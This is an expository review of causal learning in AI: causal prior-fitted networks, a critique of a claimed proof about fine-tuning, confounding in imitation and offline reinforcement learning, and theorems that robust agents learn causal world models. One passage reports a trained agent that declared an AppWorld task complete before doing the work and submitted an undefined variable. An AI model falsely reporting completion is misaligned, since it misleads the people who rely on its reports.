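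Math and Lienhart are more optimistic about sequences of separate events, such as vehicle diagnostic records. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, they argue that a model trained to predict the next event implicitly learns the conditional independences among events. Their method, TRACE, uses these to build a causal graph. Independences alone can't distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, but the order of events can help determine which way the causal links run, since effects don't precede their causes. If a hidden cause triggers one event and then another, though, the first can still appear to cause the second.

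### Practising on simulated experiments

Passive learners can also train on simulated experiments. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) used a *prior-data fitted network*, a transformer that takes a whole table of data as input and makes predictions about it without further training. The training program repeatedly draws a random structural causal model, generates an observational table from it, and then sets a treatment variable in the simulation. The network has to predict the outcome from the table. After training on millions of these models, Do-PFN can predict the effect of a treatment from a real table without being given a causal graph. On six kinds of simulated problem, it did about as well as methods that were given the true graph.

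This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the network's answers also depend on its *prior*, the mix of causal models in the simulator. If D is the table, x describes the patient and ψ stands for a causal model, the ideal prediction is

p(y | do(t), x, D) = ∫ p(y | do(t), x, ψ) · p(ψ | x, D) dψ

This is an average of what each causal model predicts, weighted by how probable the model is given the prior and the table. Suppose the simulator contains only the two coin models and draws model 1 nine times out of ten. A table in which X and Y always agree fits both models equally well, however many rows it has, so the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The predicted chance that Y is 1 after do(X=1) is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the simulator drew model 2 nine times out of ten, the prediction would be 0.55.

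Robertson and colleagues proved that Do-PFN's training aims at the best possible approximation on average over the simulated models, but they stress that this doesn't make every causal effect possible to estimate. They write that the network's success on new data "critically depends on its synthetic prior". When a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, Do-PFN gave suitably wide ranges of outcomes. But these tests used simulated data too, and a range that is right for the simulator's mix of models may be wrong for a hospital's patients.

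Later networks differ mainly in the assumptions built into their priors (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*). Do-PFN's prior is broad and includes hidden confounding. A related network lets the user add partial knowledge of the causal graph. In CausalPFN's simulated data, treatment depends only on columns that appear in the table, so the network's estimates are valid only where there is no hidden confounding. Danisman and colleagues train their network on both outcomes for each simulated patient, with and without treatment. No real dataset contains such pairs, so what the network learns about the relationship between the two outcomes comes from the simulator.

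A narrow prior can make a network too confident. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) criticises existing causal networks for giving no warning when the data can't identify an effect. CausalPFN could hardly give one, since its simulated training data never include hidden confounding. Do-PFN's wide ranges give some warning, but *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) leaves Do-PFN out of its analysis because Do-PFN overestimates uncertainty.

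The prior can cause errors even when the effect is identifiable. Melnychuk and colleagues showed that such networks can underestimate the confounding visible in the table, and that the resulting bias can persist however large the table grows. They propose a correction that doesn't require retraining the network. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, tested CausalPFN on simulated patients based on real clinical data, with every confounder in the table. In one scenario with 200 patients, its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 76.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.5 percent for an ordinary logistic regression that adjusted for the confounders.

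### A claimed proof that fine-tuning must fail

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, claim to have proved that some kinds of passive learning can't work, whatever the model's size or the amount of data. The claim covers fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples or preferences, and in-context learning. The task comes from Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which the model is told which variables correlate and which are independent, and must decide whether a causal claim follows. The correct answer is yes only if the claim is true in every causal graph that fits this information.

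The proof treats the model as computing a score for each answer by multiplying a list of fixed features by a list of weights. For a question x with a right answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻, their "kernel obstruction" theorem states that

s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how much the features of the two answers differ in direction. If δ falls to a quarter, the largest possible gap between the scores halves. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks roughly with the square of the number of variables, because the list of correlations gets longer while the two answers still differ by only a few words. Keeping the gap above a fixed size would then require ever larger weights.

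The theorem assumes that training barely changes the features. Networks often learn by changing them, and Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that a network has to leave this regime to learn new representations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the transformer of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, which developed its features during training. The proof also has a gap, since it requires the two feature lists to have the same geometric length but doesn't assume this. Two lists can point in the same direction, so that δ is 0, and still get different scores because one is longer.

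Another problem is that the argument for a small δ does not depend on causation. It relies only on a long question followed by two short answers, so it would apply equally to asking whether a long contract contains a certain clause, and language models answer many questions like that. A small gap also does not make the model's answer wrong, because the model only has to score the right answer higher.

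Roy and Parbhoo illustrate the difficulty with a chain, V1→V2→V3, and a fork, V1←V2→V3. The two are Markov equivalent, like the chain and fork in the previous section, and produce the same list of correlations. Roy and Parbhoo say that they are not equivalent and require opposite answers, but under the benchmark's rule the correct answer must be the same for both. If the question is whether V1 causes V3, the answer is no, because the list also fits the fork, where V1 does not cause V3. No learner could tell the two graphs apart from that list, so the example shows a limit of the data, not of fine-tuning.

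Their alternative, A-CBO, uses a language model whose weights stay fixed. The model proposes up to eight candidate graphs. A separate program then picks a question that would help choose between them, such as "does V3 change under do(V1=v)?", and sends it to the language model. The program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answer and lowers that of the others, then repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. On Corr2Cause, A-CBO raised the score of the language model GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100, slightly above the 92.0 of an older model fine-tuned for the task.

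Roy and Parbhoo report that A-CBO averaged 86 percent accuracy on a new benchmark with 7 to 24 variables, compared with 52 percent for a fine-tuned model. They say the correct answer to every question in this test is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100 percent. However, their dataset statistics list up to 46 percent positive examples. If all the answers are no, the fine-tuned model's low score shows that it answered yes too often, but the test doesn't measure whether it could recognise a true causal claim.

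A-CBO never sets a variable in the system. Its "interventions" are questions to a language model that has the same list of correlations as before, and the answers can't contain information about the system that the list lacks. For the chain and the fork, the model could only guess how do(V1=v) affects V3, while a few trials of setting V1 in the real system could settle it. A-CBO's gains on the original benchmark may still be real, since a model can do better when a program breaks a hard problem into small questions.

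## When does an agent's own experience remain confounded?

Acting doesn't help an agent that sets X to match the hidden coin, because the coin still influences both the action and the result. Agents often learn from data confounded in this way, sometimes including data they collected themselves.

### When a record of actions counts as an experiment

Let h be the recorded history, meaning everything in the data up to the moment of choice. Let a be the action, s′ the next state, and u any hidden facts that also affect s′. Then

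P(s′ | h, a) = Σ_u P(s′ | h, a, u) · P(u | h, a)

P(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σ_u P(s′ | h, a, u) · P(u | h)

The first line describes what followed a in the data, and the second what would follow if someone set a from outside. They differ only in how they weight each possible u. Suppose the agent chose a using only h and private randomness, such as a random number generator that affects nothing else. Then, once h is known, seeing a gives no more information about u, so P(u | h, a) = P(u | h) and the two lines are equal. The agent must also sometimes choose a after h, since otherwise the data contain no results to average.

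Hidden facts don't confound an agent's experience if they can influence its choice only through h. A poker program can't see its opponents' cards, but it can still learn from its own games what its bets achieve, given the cards it could see. However, the result covers only the effects of the agent's own actions. If pressing a button starts a motor and lights a lamp, pressing it repeatedly doesn't show whether the motor powers the lamp.

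Human demonstrations often depend on factors missing from the data. A driver may brake because of a siren that the car's camera didn't record. Old logs have the same problem, for example when a doctor chose a treatment based on an impression that was never written in the patient's file. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible.

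An agent's own experience can be confounded if its policy uses information that its model of the world lacks. In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0, so a policy of always hugging would earn 0.25 on average. Suppose the agent has hugged 95 percent of the teddies it met and 5 percent of the grizzlies. If its model predicts reward from the actions alone, without the type of bear, it will predict an average reward of 0.925 for visiting the forest and hugging. An agent planning with this model would therefore go to the forest even if it could earn 0.6 by staying at home, although the best policy in the forest earns only 0.5 on average.

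This error doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, where the starting state and the actions determine what the agent will see. For other environments, Rezende and colleagues suggest giving the model a variable through which all the policy's information about the situation reaches the action, such as the probability the policy gave to each action. The model can then estimate the reward for hugging separately in the cases where the policy favoured it and those where it didn't, and average the two as in the drug example. If the agent's experience includes a few cases of hugging grizzlies, this gives 0.25.

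### The casino

Randomising the action removes the confounding, but it can also discard information that a better policy would use. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with an invented casino. A *bandit* is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, like slot machines. The casino has two machines, whose payouts depend on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The same factors determine which machine the gambler feels like playing, though the gambler doesn't know this. All four combinations of drunk or sober and blinking or not are equally common.

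| Gambler | Lights | Impulse | Machine 1 wins | Machine 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | steady | machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| sober | blinking | machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| drunk | steady | machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| drunk | blinking | machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their impulse to play machine 1 win 10 percent of the time when sober and 20 percent when drunk, or 15 percent on average. The same is true of machine 2. If they went against their impulse and played the other machine, they would win 50 percent of the time when sober and 40 percent when drunk, or 45 percent on average. When an inspector assigns machines by coin toss, gamblers win 30 percent of the time on each machine, because half of them get the machine they would have chosen and half get the other.

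The inspector's 30 percent is correct as the average effect of each machine. It averages the half of players whose impulse agreed with the coin, who win 15 percent of the time, and the half whose impulse disagreed, who win 45 percent. Since both machines average 30 percent, an algorithm that only compares machines has no basis for choosing between them, however long it plays. Over 1,000 plays, Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, had an average regret of about 150 wins, the same as choosing at random.

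The remedy is to ask for the player's impulse before randomising, and to compare the machines separately for each impulse. Treating the impulse as an extra input reduced the regret to about 11. It fell to about 1 when the algorithm also started with records of ordinary gamblers, which already show what following an impulse pays. In this example, the impulse is as useful as seeing the hidden factors, because going against it always selects the better machine. (Bareinboim and colleagues describe the choice as a counterfactual one, since it asks how players who were about to choose one machine would have done on the other.)

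An impulse is informative only if it depends on something missing from the record. If a program computes its first choice from recorded inputs and private randomness, that choice adds no information beyond those inputs. The casino example therefore better fits an AI system that advises people, such as one that recommends treatments. If the system overrules doctors without first recording what they would have done, it loses the information in their judgement.

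### The brake light

Imitation learning usually trains a network to predict an expert's actions from recorded observations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by watching a human. One sees the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it may never start braking for a pedestrian.

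The dashboard's brake light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking well because a driver who braked a moment ago is usually still braking. Only the few frames where braking begins show that the driver is responding to the pedestrian and not to the light. Covering the dashboard prevents a model from relying on the light, so a model trained with less information can drive better. Testing on more recordings of the expert doesn't reveal that a model relies on the light, because the light predicts braking well in those too.

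The same thing happens with more realistic inputs. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a detailed driving simulation, which compared a network given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The network with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, though the numbers varied widely between runs. In the video game Pong, adding a symbol for the previous action to the screen also improved prediction and reduced the score.

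Their remedy requires the agent to interact with its environment. They trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off, then had it act using different subsets and kept the subsets that earned more reward. On two simple control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to find the inputs that caused the expert's actions. The method needs inputs that already separate causes from distractions, and they tested it only on simplified tasks to which they had added the distracting input themselves.

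Larger models still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and lists several forms. A driving network that receives its speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A *copycat* agent, the subject of *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), repeats its previous action. Robot models that receive both images and spoken or written instructions often largely ignore the wording. The only general fix so far is to have an expert label the situations that the imitator gets into, which is expensive. Otherwise, each form has needed its own fix.

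More demonstrations sometimes help. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, some imitators with the distracting input caught up when given many more examples, but others never did. If copying an input reproduces the expert's action exactly, that shortcut fits the training data perfectly, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

An imitator can also fail because the expert knew something that the imitator can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

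The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The model is then used to choose a box. It picks box 1 at random and treats that choice as evidence of where the prize is. In the records, the expert opened box 1 only when it held the prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. The right answer is 50 percent, because the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was. In symbols, P(prize | a) = 1 but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2, where a is the choice of box 1. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*.

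The remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden fact and o is what the model observes after acting, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence an informed expert's choice would have provided. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

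The extra term matters more when the model acts repeatedly. Another example from Ortega and colleagues has five slot machines. The expert plays the best one 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time, and the others 25 percent. If a model plays machine 3 and loses, the odds that 3 is the best machine, compared with any machine it didn't play, should fall to a third of their previous value. But if the model also counts its own choice as an expert's, it multiplies those odds by 6, so they double overall despite the loss. In two of the three printed sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that counted its choices this way settled mainly on a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it found the best machine in all three.

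Language models face a similar problem because they generate text one piece at a time and then read it as part of the input. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who write an author's name usually know it, so the model may then treat its guess as established and build on it. This plausibly contributes to invented facts, but neither Douglas's group nor Ortega's measured how much. Ortega's group expects the effect to be small when the rest of the input already reveals the hidden fact.

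Applying the remedy requires either a causal model of what the expert knew or a suitable form of training. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts, its action is added to the history, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's action without treating its own as the expert's. Recorded demonstrations can't supply this, because once the model departs from what the expert did, the record doesn't show how the expert would have continued. Nor can the missing steps be taken from another demonstration, since the hidden fact may have been different there. More demonstrations would not help without assumptions about what was hidden.

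### What practice repairs

*On-policy* training uses data generated by the current policy's own actions. If the data include everything the policy used, the condition from the start of this section holds, and the agent can learn that its guesses are only guesses. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five changed from game to game. The model first learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it expected the lock to open once it had set the last five switches, even though it was guessing. The researchers then trained it on its own games, labelled with whether the lock had opened.

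A measure of the gap between the agent's predictions and the real results fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate hardly changed, going from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. Practice corrected the agent's expectations, but it could not learn the code from practice. The labels were essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output is simply added to its future training text, retraining will reinforce its delusions.

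On-policy training can also correct a related error, in which the hidden factor is how well the player will play later. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, those who start with diamonds win a quarter of the time, because most of them choose hearts later. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time, although it would always follow with two more diamonds and win. If it retrains repeatedly on its own wins, it starts with diamonds half the time, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that this process converges on an optimal policy in any finite game of this general kind, as long as the model starts with some chance of making every move.

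Acting for itself doesn't help an agent if its training target depends on information it can't see. In a popular method for training language-model agents, the agent attempts a task, and training then pushes each step towards what the same model would have written with a hint in its prompt. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. The language model Qwen3-8B completed 15.5 percent of the standard test tasks before training and 30.8 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 7.7 percent after training towards the hinted version. In one example, the trained agent declared the task complete before computing anything, then submitted a variable it had never defined.

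The hinted model corresponds to the expert who knows where the prize is. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student without the hint can at best match the teacher's average behaviour over the hints the teacher might have had. With two boxes, that means opening each half the time. A teacher that already knows the answer also has no reason to show how to look it up. The expert in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, learned what it needed through recorded tests, so an imitator that could run its own tests could copy the whole method.

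Su and colleagues got better results by using the hints differently. When the agent kept failing a task, they put a hint in its prompt, let it try again, and rewarded successful attempts with the hint still in place. The agent therefore never had to imitate choices based on information it lacked. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised the average of eight scores from 25.6 to 27.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 10.6 to 16.7 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Since the distilled agents had the same kind of hints, Su and colleagues attribute their worse results to the training objective. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, instead attributes such problems to the type of hint, and describes hints that presuppose the solution as the riskiest. Both may be right, since imitating a teacher does a student little harm when the hint barely changes the teacher's behavior.

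### Learning from other agents' logs

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy entirely from logs, which is attractive when practice would be slow or dangerous. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how this can go wrong in Pong when a learner that can't see the opponent trains on data from a skilled player that can. The skilled player hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look better in the data than they are. Standard algorithms trained on these data failed to learn to play well. An algorithm that practised directly without seeing the opponent also failed, so missing information was part of the difficulty, but the confounded demonstrations made performance worse.

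Li and colleagues' method assumes the worst about whatever the log doesn't show. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the effect of an action x must lie in the range

P(x) · E[Y | x] ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) · E[Y | x] + 1 − P(x)

Here P(x) is how often the logged agent chose x, and E[Y | x] is the average reward when it did. The lower end assumes x would have earned nothing in all the other cases. In the casino, gamblers choose machine 1 half the time and win 15 percent of those plays, so the effect of machine 1 lies between 7.5 and 57.5 percent. The true value, 30 percent, is inside this range, but machine 2 has the same range, so these ranges give no basis for choosing between them. For games with many steps, the method also assumes the worst next state. It beat the standard algorithm in all twelve Atari games tested, but it guarantees only a minimum score, which may be far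 below what is possible.

Narrowing the range takes further assumptions or new data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses recorded variables as stand-ins for the hidden one, which works if they carry enough information about it. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) studies a simulated hopping robot whose logs come from an agent that could sense a joint angle the learner can't. The method uses the logs only to shape the learner's rewards during practice, so the learner still sees the effects of its own actions.

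Another option is to add randomness to the logged agents' behaviour. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) replaced a share of the experts' actions with random ones before training models to predict what happens next. Across 1,240 models, more randomness led to better predictions under new policies. Once they held the amount of randomness fixed, the quality of the extracted causal graph made no difference. In their equations, however, the experts' hidden intentions affect the next state only through recorded actions. When a hidden fact also affects the result directly, as with the two boxes, random actions that are not marked as random in the log reduce the bias without removing it. If the expert picked at random 20 percent of the time, 90 percent of the logged choices of either box would still find a prize.

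Logs of language models in use are also confounded, because users choose which model to ask. If people take their hardest problems to the strongest model, its average rating may understate how good it is. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine such a log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns each model on saved requests. They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to determine how the models compare. The log is much larger, but it only makes the estimates more precise.

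## Must an agent that adapts to changed environments have a causal model?

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a *causal world model*, which predicts the effects of interventions on the environment's variables. The result doesn't depend on the agent's design or on how it learned.

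A *distribution shift* is a change, between training and use, in the process that generates the data. In a conference talk on this work, Everitt gave the example of a medical assistant that learns from records of people who took painkillers when they felt ill. A new user takes painkillers because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. If the assistant has learned only that people on painkillers tend to be ill, it may give this user the wrong diagnosis. If its model includes the facts that illness caused people in the records to take painkillers and that the prescription has replaced this cause for the new user, it can disregard the painkillers when making a diagnosis.

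### The decision problem

In Richens and Everitt's set-up, the environment is a finite set of variables linked by a causal graph. Each variable has finitely many values, whose probabilities depend on the variable's direct causes. The set must include every common cause of variables in it. The agent sees all, some or none of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its *regret* is how much less utility it gets on average than the best possible policy would.

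The shifts are interventions on the environment. A *local intervention* replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, it might fix the variable at 1, add 2 to it, or swap 0 and 1. A *mixture* chooses between several local interventions at random, such as forcing Y to 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaving it unchanged. We can define all of these without knowing the causal graph, but some other interventions require knowing it. For example, making Y depend on X would create a cycle if Y already affects X.

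The agent receives a description of the shift and must choose a good policy without practising in the changed environment. The proof also needs two assumptions:

- The decision doesn't influence any part of the environment that affects the utility. For example, diagnosing a disease doesn't change whether the patient has it. Richens and Everitt call such tasks *unmediated*.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables. Otherwise an agent could ignore all the shifts and still do perfectly.

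### Reading a probability from a guess

Suppose an agent must guess whether a variable Y is 0 or 1 without observing anything first. It earns 1 point for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Y is normally 1 with probability q, and an observer wants to work out q from the agent's guesses alone.

The observer tells the agent that someone will force Y to 0 with probability p. The chance that Y is 1 is now (1−p)q, so the best guess is 1 while this is above one half and 0 once it is below. The guess flips when

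(1−p)q = 1/2

If the agent switches from 1 to 0 at p = 0.375, then q must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the agent would normally guess 0, the observer can announce that someone will force Y to 1 instead, and use the same method. By trying enough values of p, the observer can find q as precisely as they like, even though the agent never states a probability.

To find out whether X affects Y, the observer repeats the procedure while announcing that someone will also set X.

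| Setting of X | Guess if nobody forces Y | Guess flips at | Implied chance that Y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X=0) | 1 | p = 0.167 | 60% |
| do(X=1) | 1 | p = 0.375 | 80% |

Setting X changes the chance that Y is 1, so X must affect Y. The agent's ordinary guess is 1 in both rows, so the observer can see the difference only in the flipping points. If there are other variables, the observer also holds them fixed, so any remaining effect of X on Y must be direct.

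The observer can then work backwards to the causes of X. Suppose Z affects Y only through X, and under do(Z=1) the agent's guess flips at p = 1/3. Y is then 1 with probability 0.75. Since Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X=1 and 0.6 when X=0, we have

0.6 + 0.2 · P(X=1 | do(Z=1)) = 0.75

so X is 1 with probability 0.75. The observer has learned how Z affects X from an agent that only ever guesses Y.

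Some variables, like the painkillers, matter only because the agent sees them. Suppose an agent sees that a patient is taking painkillers and has to guess whether the patient has a disease. It knows that, with probability r, someone gave the patient the disease and didn't interfere with the painkillers. Otherwise, someone removed the disease and made the patient take painkillers. If a is the chance that a patient given the disease takes painkillers, the best guess flips when ra = 1−r. So if the guess flips at r = 5/9, a is 0.8. A similar test gives the chance that a healthy patient takes painkillers, and if the two chances differ, the disease affects painkiller use.

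The same method works for other utilities. Let one shift σ have an unknown effect, and let a second shift fix every variable at values where a different decision is best. The observer knows the utility function, and so knows how much better one decision is than the other under the second shift. Call this difference Δ₀, and call the same difference under σ Δ₁. If σ happens with probability r and the second shift happens otherwise, the two decisions are equally good when

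rΔ₁ + (1−r)Δ₀ = 0

The agent's switching point gives r, and the observer can then solve for Δ₁. In the first example, leaving Y alone corresponds to σ, so r = 1−p = 0.625. When Y is certainly 0, guessing 0 is better than guessing 1 by Δ₀ = 1, so Δ₁ = −0.6. This is the 20 percent chance that guessing 0 is right minus the 80 percent chance that guessing 1 is right.

Richens and Everitt's Theorem 1 generalises this argument. For almost every decision problem that meets the two assumptions, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. The exceptions are finely tuned cases. For example, if X changes how widely Y varies but not Y's average, and the expected utility depends only on that average, then no decision depends on X.

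### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is perfect, so Theorem 2 allows some regret, δ, under every shift. If δ is 0.05 in the guessing task, the agent can flip its guess wherever the two guesses differ in expected reward by no more than 0.05. If q is 0.8, it can flip anywhere between p = 0.344 and p = 0.406, so the observer's estimate of q can be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

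These errors can hide weak arrows. If X changed the chance that Y is 1 by only two percentage points, the observer couldn't distinguish its effect from the agent's mistakes. Richens and Everitt's method includes an arrow only when the margins of error can't explain the difference, so it can miss weak causes but doesn't add false ones.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, argues that this part of the proof relies on unstated assumptions, including that a near-optimal agent doesn't randomise. An agent with a small regret allowance could indeed choose the worse guess occasionally, even far from the true flipping point. In the guessing task, the observer can easily fix this by using whichever guess the agent makes more often. This only doubles the margin, because an agent that chooses the worse guess at least half the time loses at least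 half the difference in reward.

Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables that could be 0 or 1 and an arrow from one to the other. The method used only which of two decisions a simulated agent chose under each shift. When the regret limit was 30 percent of the original difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method identified the arrow's direction correctly in about 90 percent of the environments, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with the limit. But the agents weren't trained. A program calculated the best decision for each environment and then added mistakes, so the simulation tests how well an observer can extract a causal model from a robust agent, not whether training produces such agents.

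Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the causal model can work out the best policy under any of these shifts, for any utility that depends on the same variables, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. An agent that can guess Y under every shift therefore has enough information for any other task that depends only on Y and its causes. (*General agents contain world models*, a 2025 paper, has a related theorem for agents that can reach many goals.)

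### What the theorem adds to the causal hierarchy

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that even complete observational knowledge almost never settles every question about interventions. An agent might still do well without a causal model, since the unsettled questions might not affect its decisions. But Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that if an agent faces all these shifts, its best policies determine the answer to every interventional question about the variables that influence the utility. The two theorems are consistent because a policy that is right under every intervention already contains interventional knowledge. However, the causal model recovered from these policies gives only the probabilities of each variable's values given its causes, which in general don't settle counterfactual questions.

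Together, the theorems limit what training can achieve. Suppose records show that X and Y agree 90 percent of the time and that each is 1 half the time. Either X affects Y or Y affects X, and the records fit both. An agent trained on these records then has to guess Y after someone sets X to 1 and, with probability 0.2, forces Y to 0. If X affects Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.72 and the best guess is 1. If Y affects X, the probability is 0.4 and the best guess is 0. No agent with only these records can be sure of choosing correctly, however large it is.

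More data can help show whether Y affects X, even without further examples of X and Y together. If someone intervenes on Y and the distribution of X changes, Y must affect X. But Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however strong its incentive to do so. Training on many environments creates that incentive, because agents without a causal model will fail in some of them. Whether reinforcement learning produces agents robust enough to succeed in all of them is an empirical question.

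### How much the agent has to cope with

Another LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect shifts through their senses, while the agent in the theorem receives a description of the shift from outside the causal graph. Richens and Everitt answer that coping with an unannounced shift is harder, and that an agent able to do so could also receive the description and ignore it, so the theorem would still apply. One of them repeated this point in a comment on the post.

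This answer is logically sound, but often no agent could meet the harder condition. In the guessing task, the agent sees nothing before it guesses, so without an announcement it would have to follow the same policy under every shift and would do badly under some of them. Agents with sensors can do better by inferring what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks the probability of each state of the world and each shift. But the planner represents shifts as changes to a causal model, so it can't be evidence that an agent without a causal model would have to acquire one.

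The ban on practice also matters. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases that nobody can observe directly. After a treatment cures one disease across the whole population, the doctor finds a new policy by trial and error. An observer who saw how the doctor's policies changed after such treatments could work out how the diseases affect each other, even if the doctor never knew this. A simple bandit algorithm could reach the same policies by trying both options in each new population. The causal information would then have come from the new trials, so the agent needn't have had it beforehand.

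Richens and Everitt's conclusion that an agent must already have learned a causal model therefore applies only to agents that adapt without retraining, the case they say interests them. Many systems that act can practise after their environment changes, so their eventual success isn't evidence that they had a causal model before the change.

The shifts must also cover every variable that matters, including hidden ones. In the guessing task, suppose people sometimes set X but never force Y. Y is 1 at least 60 percent of the time whatever happens to X, so an agent that always guesses 1 has no regret and doesn't need to know anything about X. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* points out that mixtures of local interventions can give a variable any distribution, which makes the required robustness very broad. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to need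 less causal knowledge, but still some. Their theorems don't establish how much.

### When actions change the environment

The assumption that tasks are unmediated allows for classification and prediction but excludes most reinforcement learning, where agents earn reward by changing their surroundings. This is a serious restriction for a question about systems that act. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says that the assumption leaves "a very limited set of decision tasks". Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to other tasks, since they used the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

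Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. One of their examples is an agent that controls a sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The agent knows the month and earns a reward for wet grass, minus a penalty for using water. The original theorem doesn't apply because the sprinkler affects the reward partly by wetting the grass.

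An earlier workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes an algorithm that recovers the causal model from the same switching points. It requires a perfect agent, and the observer must already know which variables the agent's decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and the probabilities involved. In the sprinkler example, these assumptions already give the observer the whole causal graph, so the algorithm only has to find the remaining probabilities, such as how often it rains in each month.

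The workshop algorithm takes the direct effects of the agent's actions as given and recovers the causal structure around them. So it doesn't recover what the agent knows about those effects, which is the kind of causal knowledge that acting is most likely to provide. The agent may still have this knowledge, because the assumption is about what the observer knows.

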